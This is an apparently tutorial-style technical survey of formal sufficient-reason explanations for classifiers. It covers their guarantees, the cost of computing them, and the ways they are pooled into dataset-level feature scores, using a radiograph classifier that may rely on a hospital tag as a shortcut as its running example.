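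Pruning also depends on details of the sample unrelated to the classifier. Without the ten untagged positive images, {O}, {E} and {T} would all cover the same 40 images, so none would strictly subsume another and all three would survive. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest version keeps one explanation from each group with equal coverage, so it could then return either the tag or an opacity for either classifier.

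Cooper and Amgoud prove that pruning leaves the minimal reasons unchanged if R is the whole feature space and there are no constraints. {O, E} no longer subsumes {T} there, since {T} also covers tagged images without both signs of disease. An auditor looking for shortcuts can therefore prune safely by coverage over the whole space, but pruning over a dataset tends to remove a shortcut whenever a legitimate feature is present in every image that contains the shortcut and a few more.

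### Guarantees near one input

Another way to shrink R is to cover only inputs close to the one in question:

$$R = \{\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F} : \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v} \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon\}$$

The norm p defines the distance between inputs, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, connect this version with adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. A set S is sufficient if fixing its features leaves no adversarial example within distance ε. According to *Logic-Based Explainability*, a 2024 overview of the field, the guarantee is only local, but existing tools for checking robustness can compute it.

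Here a reason that contains the tag does prove reliance. Giving **y** the same tag value as **v** can only bring it closer to **v**, so the edited input remains in R and the proof still holds. But a feature's absence from a reason proves little. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier with three numerical features that outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only whole-space reason contains all three features. If the absolute changes to the features may add up to at most 1, then x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3 while x₁ stays at 1, so {x₁} is sufficient without the other two features.

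Suppose R for the radiographs includes only inputs that differ from **v** in at most one feature. For the tag-using classifier, the reason for each of the 50 negative images is {T} alone. But on the 40 tagged images no single change alters the output, so the empty set is sufficient and the reason omits the tag. Allowing two changes gives the same reasons as using the whole input space. With real images, R often limits how far each pixel may change, and a small limit rules out adding a white tag to a dark corner, so the reasons could omit a tag that the classifier depends on heavily.

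The term "abductive explanation" may not reveal which guarantee a method offers. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, uses it for the distance-restricted version, whereas earlier work used it for whole-space reasons.

### Guarantees with a set probability

Instead of shrinking R, a probabilistic reason tolerates some exceptions. S is sufficient if

$$\Pr_{\mathbf{x} \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v}) \,\big|\, x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \geq \delta$$

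so that inputs drawn from the distribution 𝒟 which share the values in S get the same class with probability at least δ. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, present this as giving up absolute rigour for smaller reasons. The reduction can be large. In a decision-tree example from Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, the only whole-space reason has three features. With δ = 0.7, one of them is enough, because 14 of the 20 inputs that share its value get the same class.

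Whether the tag's presence in an explanation proves that the classifier relies on it depends on the distribution. If the features vary independently and the probability reaches δ only when the tag is fixed, the classifier must rely on the tag, since fixing a feature that it ignored would leave the probability unchanged. If the features are correlated, this doesn't follow. When 𝒟 is the distribution of the 100 radiographs, both classifiers output 1 for a tagged image with probability 1, so {T} is again a false alarm for the tag-free classifier. Bassan and colleagues note that a dataset is a natural substitute for the true distribution, which nobody can compute. In a shortcut audit, though, using the dataset brings back the correlation that the auditor is trying to separate from reliance.

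With a probabilistic guarantee, adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, which never happens with the absolute guarantees above. Suppose that all combinations of O, E and T are equally likely. The tag-using classifier then outputs 1 with probability 3/4 for an image with an opacity, but with probability only 1/2 for an image with an opacity and no tag. For an untagged positive image and δ = 0.7, {O} is therefore sufficient while {O, T} is not.

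### Guarantees against one baseline

The least demanding version replaces the features outside S with fixed baseline values **z**, such as a black patch in an image, and checks a single composite input:

$$\kappa(\mathbf{v}_S; \mathbf{z}_{\bar{S}}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

The bar over S denotes the remaining features. If S passes this test but fails once the tag is also set to its baseline value, the auditor has two inputs that differ only in the tag and get different classes. Those two runs prove that the classifier relies on the tag, so masking can be informative despite its weak guarantee.

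But the result depends heavily on the baseline **z**. If the baseline is an image with no opacity, no effusion and no tag, {T} is a reason for the tag-using classifier on the 40 tagged images, but not for the tag-free one. With the same baseline, the empty set is already sufficient on the 50 negative images, because they get the same output as the baseline, so the tag appears in no reason. If the baseline has all three features, the tag appears in the reasons for the negative images and disappears from those for the tagged ones. An auditor who tried only one baseline would see the dependence on the tag in one group and miss it in the other.

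*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) gives language models as an example with a natural baseline, since some learn during pre-training to handle a special token for missing words. For other models, the composite input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's response to it may misrepresent which features are sufficient on ordinary inputs. If the output changes between two composites, that still proves that the classifier relies on the tag for some inputs, but possibly only for images that no hospital would produce.

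## Can sufficient reasons be computed for a whole dataset?

To pool explanations, an auditor needs at least one sufficient reason for each decision, and some scores require every sufficient reason for the decision. The radiograph classifier is small enough to work through by hand, but for a trained model, a program has to search for the reasons. The search time depends on the type of model, the number of features and the inputs that the guarantee covers.

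### Finding one reason by deletion

The standard method is the greedy procedure that Sonna and colleagues used, which tries dropping the features one at a time. Each time, a solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, looks for an input that matches the values still fixed but gets a different class. The feature goes back in if the solver finds such an input and stays out if the solver proves that none exists.

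Suppose a bright radiograph has no opacity, effusion or tag, and the classifier labels it "no disease". Suppose also that the algorithm tries the features in the order O, E, T, B.

| Feature tried | Values still fixed | Input with output 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | E = 0, T = 0, B = 1 | none | O stays out |
| E | T = 0, B = 1 | one with O = 1, E = 1 | E goes back |
| T | E = 0, B = 1 | one with T = 1 | T goes back |
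| B | E = 0, T = 0 | none | B stays out |

The sufficient reason is {E, T}. One pass is enough because a feature that was needed when more of the other features were fixed is still needed when fewer are fixed.

The third call also provides a pair of inputs that proves the classifier relies on the tag. The call returns an input with a tag and no effusion, which the classifier labels as diseased. Removing only the tag changes the output to 0.

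Deletion makes one solver call per feature, so it needs four calls for this image and 400 for the whole dataset. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so 10,000 of them would need 7.84 million calls. Reusing reasons can avoid some of these calls. For example, the auditor can confirm that {E, T} is a reason for all 50 negative radiographs just by comparing feature values. But two photographs seldom share the values of hundreds of pixels, and a guarantee that covers only inputs near one image may not hold near another.

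### Finding every reason with MARCO

To list all the reasons for a decision, researchers mostly use MARCO, an algorithm from the study of constraints that cannot all hold at once. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, use a version that keeps one list of sufficient reasons and one of contrastive explanations. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose a minimal set of features that hits every reason found so far and is not yet on the contrastive list.
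2. Use the solver to check whether changing those features can change the decision.
3. If it can, add the set to the contrastive list. If it cannot, the other features are sufficient, so run deletion on them and add the result to the list of reasons.

When no new hitting sets remain, the duality between the two kinds of explanation guarantees that both lists are complete. The algorithm runs as follows on a bright, tagged radiograph with both signs of disease.

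| Set chosen | Can changing it change the output? | Added to the lists |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | reason {T} |
| {T} | no | reason {O, E} |
| {O, T} | yes | contrastive explanation {O, T} |
| {E, T} | yes | contrastive explanation {E, T} |

This takes 11 solver calls, compared with four for a single reason. In the second round the tag is free to vary, so the new reason cannot contain it. MARCO therefore finds {O, E} even though deletion in this order returns {T}.

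The number of sufficient reasons for a single decision can grow exponentially with the number of features. Cooper and Amgoud give an example of a decision with 184,757 reasons. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) reports that in practice the number is often small enough to list them all.

### Stopping early

MARCO is an anytime algorithm, so the auditor can stop it at any point and use the reasons found so far. Formal feature attribution (FFA), the share of a decision's reasons that contain a given feature, is then an estimate. For the tagged radiograph, the tag's estimated FFA is 1 after the first round and 1/2, the exact value, after the second. If the tag had been the first feature tested for deletion, the estimate would have started at 0.

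Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey measured the effect of stopping early in experiments with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They shrank chest radiographs from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset to 10 × 10 pixels so they could compute exact scores for 15 of them.

| Time per image | Total error over 100 pixels | Rank agreement with exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.37 | 0.58 |
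| 1 minute | 3.78 | 0.79 |
| 10 minutes | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| 20 minutes | 1.64 | 0.92 |

The rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of pixels in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. At ten seconds per image, an auditor could process 10,000 images in 28 hours. An error of 5.37 averages about 0.05 per pixel, but a hospital tag might occupy two or three of the 100 pixels, and the error on those could be much larger.

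Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey could not compute exact scores at the original size of 28 × 28 pixels, so they compared their estimates with those from a two-hour run. Agreement rose from 0.34 after ten seconds to 0.87 after an hour. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the two-hour list is incomplete and includes reasons the algorithm had already found in the first hour. They leave open whether the estimates converge quickly in general.

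If the search stops early, a positive score still means that the tag appears in a reason the solver has checked, and finding further reasons cannot change that. A score of zero may only mean that the search has not yet found the reasons that contain the tag.

The early reasons are also not a random sample. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of running MARCO. The version described above searches for contrastive explanations and finds reasons as a by-product. Each new reason must avoid every feature in a set that overlaps all the earlier reasons. This makes the reasons diverse, so the first estimates are good. The other version searches for reasons directly and finds more of them, but the early ones resemble each other.

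The direct version is much faster in the long run. Across 75 small images and short texts, it took 3,255 seconds on average to find every reason, compared with 19,312 for the version that aims for contrastive explanations. Yu, Farr and colleagues therefore start with contrastive explanations and switch to the direct version once the size of the contrastive explanations settles or the reasons become much larger than them. This took 3,510 seconds on average and kept the better early estimates. Times varied widely between inputs, from two seconds to eight hours for the direct version.

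### Which parts are hard?

Deletion finds a minimal reason, which may not be the smallest one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that finding a minimal reason takes only as many checks as there are features, whereas finding the smallest requires optimising over hitting sets. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for neural networks the smallest reason is hard even to approximate. If the reason must be sufficient throughout a region of inputs, getting within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest size, where n is the number of features, is harder than any problem in NP, under standard assumptions. An auditor can avoid this problem because pooling doesn't need the smallest reason.

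Exact scores are harder to compute. The tag's FFA is above zero exactly when some reason contains the tag. To decide this, a program may have to find a suitable set of feature values and also prove that every input matching it gets the same prediction. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey note that this problem is believed to be harder than NP even for classifiers written as an "or" of "and" conditions, like the radiograph formula.

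Computing FFA scores is still hard when all the contrastive explanations are known. Yu, Farr and colleagues show that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, even if each explanation has only two features. Such pairs form a graph, with features as points and pairs as lines, and the reasons are the minimal sets of points that touch every line. Suppose there are N such sets, and we add a new feature that forms a pair with every old one. Each of the N sets plus the new feature is now a reason, and so is the set of all the old features. The new feature is in N of these N + 1 reasons, so its score is N/(N + 1). Computing that score would therefore reveal N, and counting these sets is known to be hard.

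### Linear models and trees

Logistic regression, which weighs and adds up the features, is among the easiest cases. Raising a given feature always moves the result in the same direction, so the worst values for the free features are easy to find. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey computed exact scores within a second per instance for models that predict software defects from 13 or 16 features.

Sufficient reasons are also easy to compute for a single decision tree. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a program follows every branch that their values allow and checks whether all the leaves it reaches have the same class.

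Explanations are harder to compute for models made of many trees because the trees interact. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that if the number of trees is fixed, most kinds of explanation take polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is the exception. Even the polynomial algorithms take time on the order of mᵏ, where k is the number of trees and m is their size. For example, 25 trees with eight leaves each have about 4 × 10²² combinations of leaves.

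Solvers can rule out most of these combinations without trying them. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to write boosted trees as constraints: each path becomes a rule that if its tests hold, the tree outputs the number at its leaf. The sum of these numbers decides the class. In an example from Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, three trees predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the sum is −0.4073, and a negative sum means a lower income. If only his education and hours are fixed, the largest sum that any other values can produce is

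$$0.0770 - 0.0200 - 0.0580 = -0.0010$$

which is still negative, so education and hours are sufficient.

They used this approach to find all the reasons for every test instance in 11 tabular datasets with up to 15 features, where the models were boosted trees with 25 trees per class. So for small tables, an auditor can already pool complete lists of exact reasons across a whole dataset.

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, into a circuit from which a program can list reasons. This suits pooling because one conversion produces a circuit that works for every instance. The conversion worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets.

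### Neural networks

For a neural network, each deletion step is a verification query that checks whether any permitted change to the free features can change the class. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each free feature take any value in its full range, which gives an exact guarantee. Most work on images allows only small changes to each pixel, so its guarantee holds only near the original image.

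Verification programs usually work with bounds on the values that a network's units can take. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, using a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the input (0, 1, 1). If the second and third inputs are fixed and the first is free, a hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 can take values from 3 to 5. Propagating these ranges through the network gives a score of 15 to 22 for one class and 46 to 55 for the other. The ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient for the prediction.

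If the ranges overlap, the class may be able to change, or the bounds may be too loose. The program then splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a hidden unit is active, and computes tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can double with every split. The general problem is NP-complete, and in practice programs stop at a time limit.

#### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the computation needed by merging hidden units that behave similarly. The merged network outputs ranges wide enough to include everything the original could output, so a set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse does not always hold. In their example, the third input alone is sufficient for the original network, but the merged network gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. Splitting one unit off again narrows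 these to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the third input is shown to be sufficient.

Their algorithm starts with a heavily merged network and splits units only when necessary. It finds the same minimal reason as ordinary deletion, with the same local guarantee. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB (traffic signs). Two faster methods based on sampling, Anchors and SIS, returned sufficient sets for at most 25% of the images.

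#### Faster queries, and what a timeout means

FaVeX, the program in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), saves time by reusing work between queries. It tests pixels in batches and keeps the case splits from earlier queries. When it searches for an input that changes the predicted class, it starts from the one that has come closest so far. For a CIFAR-10 network with 100 hidden units, the average time per image fell from 468 to 14 seconds.

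On larger networks, a pixel may appear in a reason only because a solver query timed out. Deletion has to keep the pixel in that case, since dropping it hasn't been proven safe. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tried ordinary deletion on an MNIST network with 230,000 hidden units, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It took about four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average, all of them because of timeouts. The resulting sets are still sufficient, but they don't prove that the network relies on any of those pixels. If an auditor pooled such sets, the pixel counts would partly reflect timeouts.

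FaVeX can report the unresolved pixels separately and let them vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find inputs that change the class. In 74 minutes on the same network, it found such inputs for 207 pixels per image and left 249 unresolved. The 207 need a further check, because the unresolved pixels also vary and may have caused the change by themselves. For each of these pixels, the auditor can restore its original value and run the network again. If the original class returns, the network relies on that pixel.

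A method can also save time by proving something other than sufficiency. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which ranks the pixels by sensitivity and uses binary search, so it needs about ten queries for an MNIST image instead of 784. ViTaX took 12 seconds per image, compared with 700 for VeriX, an earlier deletion-based program. But it proves that small changes to the selected pixels cannot change the decision to one particular other class, such as from a stop sign to "60 km/h". That does not make the selected pixels sufficient for the decision, so they cannot be pooled as sufficient reasons.

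#### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output a set of features along with its prediction. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the set replaced. The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises sets that do not preserve the prediction, and the third penalises large sets. The weights λ and ξ control the balance between them.

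They applied this to ResNet50, a large image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The network produced each set in about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the sets contained 0.46% of the input on average. In 80.88% of cases, the set preserved the prediction when an attack program altered the other pixels. Accuracy fell by 4.7%. They also applied the method to BERT, a language model. For film reviews, the selected words preserved 98.05% of predictions when a mask token replaced the rest.

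These sets have no formal guarantee, since one failed attack does not prove that every other attack would fail. They also need not be minimal, so finding a hospital tag in one wouldn't prove that the network relies on it. And they explain the newly trained network, which may rely on different features from the network the auditor wanted to examine.

### How far does this reach?

The table extends the reported averages to 10,000 inputs processed one after another. The experiments used different hardware, so only large differences mean much.

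| Model and data | Output | Guarantee | Time per input | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 13–16 features | all reasons | exact | under 1 second | under 3 hours |
| Boosted trees, 10 × 10 images and short texts | all reasons | exact | 3,255 seconds | 1 year |
| Neural network with abstraction, MNIST | one reason | local | 122 seconds | 14 days |
| Neural network with abstraction, CIFAR-10 | one reason | local | 1,181 seconds | 4.5 months |
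| Neural network with abstraction, GTSRB | one reason | local | 10,235 seconds | 3.2 years |
| 230,000-unit network with FaVeX, MNIST | one set, partly unresolved | local | 4,447 seconds | 1.4 years |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | one set | learned | 0.0001 seconds | 1 second |

An auditor with many machines could divide the work, since each decision is a separate problem. Even so, the image experiments with formal guarantees were small. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues averaged their times over 100 images per dataset, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used three images for their largest network.

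That network has 17 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. *FAME* computed sets for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on CIFAR-10. These sets are provably sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. For networks the size of ResNet50 on full-size photographs, only the learned sets were available.

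## How are the explanations of many decisions turned into scores?

To score features over a whole dataset, the auditor first combines the sufficient reasons for each decision into a number for every feature, then combines those numbers over all the decisions. The choices made in each step can change which feature looks most important. The calculations below assume a complete list of whole-space reasons for each decision.

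### Scoring one decision

The simplest score is formal feature attribution (FFA), which Yu and colleagues introduced. If 𝔸 is the set of all sufficient reasons for the decision, the score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{|\{S \in \mathbb{A} : i \in S\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

The boosted trees' prediction of the salesman's income has two reasons, {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. Education appears in both, so it scores 1, while hours and marital status each appear in one and score 1/2. A feature scores above 0 exactly when it is relevant to the decision, and 1 exactly when it is necessary.

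FFA ignores the size of the reasons. On a tagged radiograph, with the reasons {O, E} and {T}, all three features score 1/2, although the tag is sufficient alone and an opacity is not. Weighted FFA corrects for this by dividing each reason's weight equally among its features:

$$\mathrm{wFFA}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{S \in \mathbb{A},\, i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|}$$

The tag now scores 1/2, and the opacity and effusion score 1/4 each. Weighted scores always add up to 1, while plain FFA scores add up to the average size of a reason, which is 1.5 here. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the two versions were almost identical after rescaling.

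*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* takes two similar scores from the theory of voting, where a power index measures how much influence each voter has. Features correspond to voters, and a sufficient set corresponds to a coalition with enough votes to win. The Holler-Packel index of a feature is the number of reasons that contain it. The Deegan-Packel index is the sum of 1/|S| over those reasons, where |S| is the number of features in reason S. A third score, the responsibility index, comes from work on causation and equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

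In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old with a credit score of 0 and 50,000 in the bank applies for a real-estate loan. A rule-based model rejects the application, and the reasons are {age, credit}, {age, bank} and {bank, credit, purpose}.

| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Credit | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Bank | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
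| Purpose | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only the Deegan-Packel index ranks age above credit and bank balance, because both reasons that contain age are short. The paper does not favour any of the three indices.

The Holler-Packel index is FFA without the division by the number of reasons, and the Deegan-Packel index is weighted FFA without that division. The division cannot change the ranking of features within one decision, but it can change the result over many decisions.

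### The axioms behind the indices

*Axiomatic Aggregations* justifies each index by listing properties that only that index satisfies. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices share three:

- Minimal monotonicity compares a feature's score in two cases, which may involve different inputs or models. If all the reasons that contain the feature in one case also occur in the other, its score in the other case must be at least as high. If the two sets of reasons are equal, so are the scores.
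- Symmetry means that renumbering the features does not change their scores.
- The null-feature property gives 0 to any feature that is in no reason.

A fourth property, efficiency, fixes what the scores add up to. The only possible score is the Holler-Packel index if they add up to the combined size of all the reasons, and the Deegan-Packel index if they add up to the number of reasons.

The proof is by induction on the number of reasons for a decision. If there is only one reason, symmetry gives its features equal scores, all other features get 0, and the total determines the value. If there are several, monotonicity gives a feature missing from at least one of them the same score it would have if the decision had only the reasons that contain it. That case has fewer reasons, so its scores are already determined. Any features in every reason share the rest of the total equally.

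The responsibility index keeps symmetry and the null-feature property but needs a different kind of monotonicity, in which only the size of a feature's smallest reason counts. It also needs a rule that a feature whose only reason is itself scores 1, and a rule for merging several features into one. The merged feature cannot score more than the original features' total, and it scores exactly that total if those features made up the smallest reason containing each of them. For example, merging O and E on an untagged positive radiograph gives a feature that is sufficient alone and scores 1, so O and E must have scored 1/2 each.

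No score can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null-feature property and also add up to 1 for every decision. If {1, 2} is the only reason for a decision, features 1 and 2 must score 1/2 each. If another decision has the reasons {1, 2} and {3, 4}, features 1 and 2 must still score 1/2 each, because the reasons that contain them have not changed. For the same reason, features 3 and 4 must score 1/2 each, so the total is 2.

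The only reason that contains the opacity is {O, E}, on both the tagged and the untagged positive radiographs. The opacity's Holler-Packel index is 1 in both groups, but its FFA is 1 on the untagged images and 1/2 on the tagged ones, where {T} is a second reason. An auditor cannot both give every decision the same total weight, as weighted FFA does, and give a feature the same score wherever it has the same reasons.

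*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists minimal monotonicity as a property of the divided scores. Its version compares two features within one decision, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

### Rankings that depend on the score

Létoffé and colleagues also give examples where an index ranks features badly. If the reasons are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, features 2 to 5 have an FFA of 2/3, while feature 1 has only 1/3, although it settles the decision alone. A hospital tag could be such a feature. Weighted FFA ranks feature 1 first, with 1/3 against 2/15. Responsibility can instead rank a feature too low when it appears in many reasons. A feature in a single reason of size two scores 1/2, while a feature in ten reasons of size three scores only 1/3.

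The auditor could instead count contrastive explanations, which can rank features differently from sufficient reasons despite the duality between them. For the classifier x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)) and an input where all four features are true, the sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Feature 1 is in both, so it ranks first by that count. The contrastive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so feature 2 ranks first when the auditor counts those.

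*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses information that FFA leaves out. It weights each contrastive explanation by the number of inputs that differ in exactly those features and get a different decision, then divides the weight equally among the features. In the paper's example, the sufficient reasons are all three pairs of three features, so each feature has an FFA of 2/3. The same pairs are the contrastive explanations, and {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have 1, 4 and 2 such inputs. The new scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 5/6, 1/2 and 1. On a dataset about reoffending, the top features by this score and by weighted FFA often differed, even though both scores come from exact explanations.

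### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. To compute it, we add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each feature makes to some measure of value. In SHAP, the value of a set of features is the model's expected output when those features are fixed and the others vary.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show how this can go wrong with a model of two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 for x₂ = 0 and 3/2 for x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the only sufficient reason is {x₁}. The expected output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 5/4 with x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are therefore

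$$\text{for } x_1:\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\right) = 0$$

$$\text{for } x_2:\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Feature x₁ determines the output but gets no credit, because fixing it raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The feature that appears in no reason gets all the credit.

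Shapley values can also misrank features in models without numerical outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the feature with the largest absolute score does not appear in any reason.

One could defend Shapley values by saying that they measure something different from sufficient reasons. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that no sensible meaning of importance could give 0 to a feature that is crucial to the prediction. This is convincing for the zero in the example above, but less convincing for the credit Shapley values give to irrelevant features, at least when the question is whether a model relies on a shortcut.

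The only reason for an untagged positive radiograph is {O, E}. If all combinations of values are equally likely, the tag's Shapley value is −5/24, or about −0.21. Fixing the tag as absent lowers the expected output from 5/8 to 1/4 when nothing else is fixed. The score is misleading about this decision, which did not depend on the tag. But under the same assumption, the tag would score exactly 0 if the classifier ignored it, so the −0.21 proves that the classifier relies on the tag for some inputs. This proof requires independent features and exact Shapley values, whereas SHAP usually estimates them. A score of 0 does not establish whether the classifier relies on a feature, as x₁ shows.

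The 2026 paper still uses the Shapley value, but it gives a set of features a value of 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it appears in no reason. On a tagged radiograph, the tag scores 2/3, and the opacity and effusion each score 1/6.

For complex models, however, the paper's tool, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only against a sample, such as the training data. This causes the same false alarms as dataset-restricted reasons. Over the 100 radiographs, the tag would score 1/3 on each tagged image even for the classifier that ignores it.

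Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets and reported essentially no correlation. That is true of the image network, where the average overlap was 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not of the two decision trees, where it was 0.84 and 0.70. Yu and colleagues found little agreement between FFA and either LIME or SHAP, with average rank correlations ranging from −0.39 to 0.27 over 11 tabular datasets. They treat the difference as an error in LIME and SHAP, which assumes that FFA is the right standard.

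### Averaging over the radiographs

The simplest second step is to average each feature's score over the dataset. The tag's FFA is 1/2 on the 40 tagged images, 0 on the ten untagged positive ones and 1 on the 50 negative ones, so its mean is

$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.70$$

The other scores work in the same way. Opacity and effusion always have equal means.

| Measure | Tag | Opacity or effusion |
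|---|---|---|
| Mean FFA | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Mean weighted FFA | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Mean responsibility | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Mean Holler-Packel index | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Mean Deegan-Packel index | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean Shapley value, based on sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Share of decisions that change if only this feature changes | 50% | 10% |

Every measure ranks the tag first and would give it a score of 0 for the classifier that ignores it. Changing only the tag changes 50% of the decisions, although its mean FFA is 0.70, so mean FFA is not the share of decisions that the tag determined.

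FFA is 1 when a feature is necessary for a decision, 0 when it is irrelevant and between 0 and 1 otherwise. A feature's mean FFA therefore lies between the share of decisions for which it is necessary and the share for which it is relevant. These shares are 50% and 90% for the tag, and 10% and 100% for the opacity. Reporting both shares gives the auditor more information than reporting the mean.

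Similar means can also come from different images. The tag's mean FFA is 0.70, of which 0.50 comes from the negative images, where the decision depended on the tag. Its mean responsibility is 0.65, of which 0.40 comes from the tagged images, even though removing the tag from them does not change the decision. Responsibility is therefore better at finding images where the shortcut alone would be enough, and FFA is better at finding images where the decision depended on it.

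#### Why raw counts can mislead

An auditor might instead put all the reasons into one list and count how many contain each feature. The 100 radiographs have 190 reasons, of which 140 (74%) contain the tag. This share is higher than the mean FFA because the untagged positive images, where the tag is irrelevant, have only one reason each and so count for less.

The distortion can be much larger. Suppose a classifier outputs "disease" if an image has the tag or at least ten of twenty findings. Of 100 images, 99 have the tag and no findings, and the last has all twenty findings and no tag. {T} is the only reason for each of the 99 decisions. For the last image, any ten findings form a reason, which makes 184,756 reasons, and each finding is in 92,378 of them. The raw count is therefore 92,378 for each finding and only 99 for the tag, whereas the mean FFA is 0.005 for each finding and 0.99 for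 the tag.

### What an average hides

Mean FFA gives each decision equal weight, so it can hide a feature that matters only in a small group. Suppose the original radiograph classifier, (O ∧ E) ∨ T, receives 980 untagged images with both signs of disease and 20 untagged images with neither. The tag's mean FFA is now 0.02. Yet the tag is in every reason for the 20 healthy patients, and adding it to their images would change all 20 decisions. The mean would be the same if the tag were in one of fifty reasons for each of the 1,000 patients, which would be much less worrying.

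Splitting the scores by the classifier's output is an easy remedy. On the original 100 radiographs it gives the following mean FFA scores:

| Images | Tag | Opacity | Effusion | Decisions that change with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 positive | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 50 negative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

The tag ranks last among the positive decisions and first among the negative ones. An auditor worried mainly about false diagnoses of disease might pool only the positive decisions, and would then rank the tag below both legitimate signs.

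The auditor can split the data by hospital, sex or age in the same way. If the relevant group is unknown, a histogram of the scores for single decisions can show a cluster near 1 that the mean hides. Chance patterns are more likely in small groups, so a split chosen after seeing the scores needs to be checked on new data.

Averages of single features also lose the combinations. Opacity and effusion have the same mean FFA in both rows of the table. But they are always together in the reasons for positive decisions and never together in the reasons for negative ones. To keep this information, the auditor can count whole reasons, including their values, once for each decision:

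| Reason | Output | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and effusion | disease | 50 |
| No opacity and no tag | no disease | 50 |
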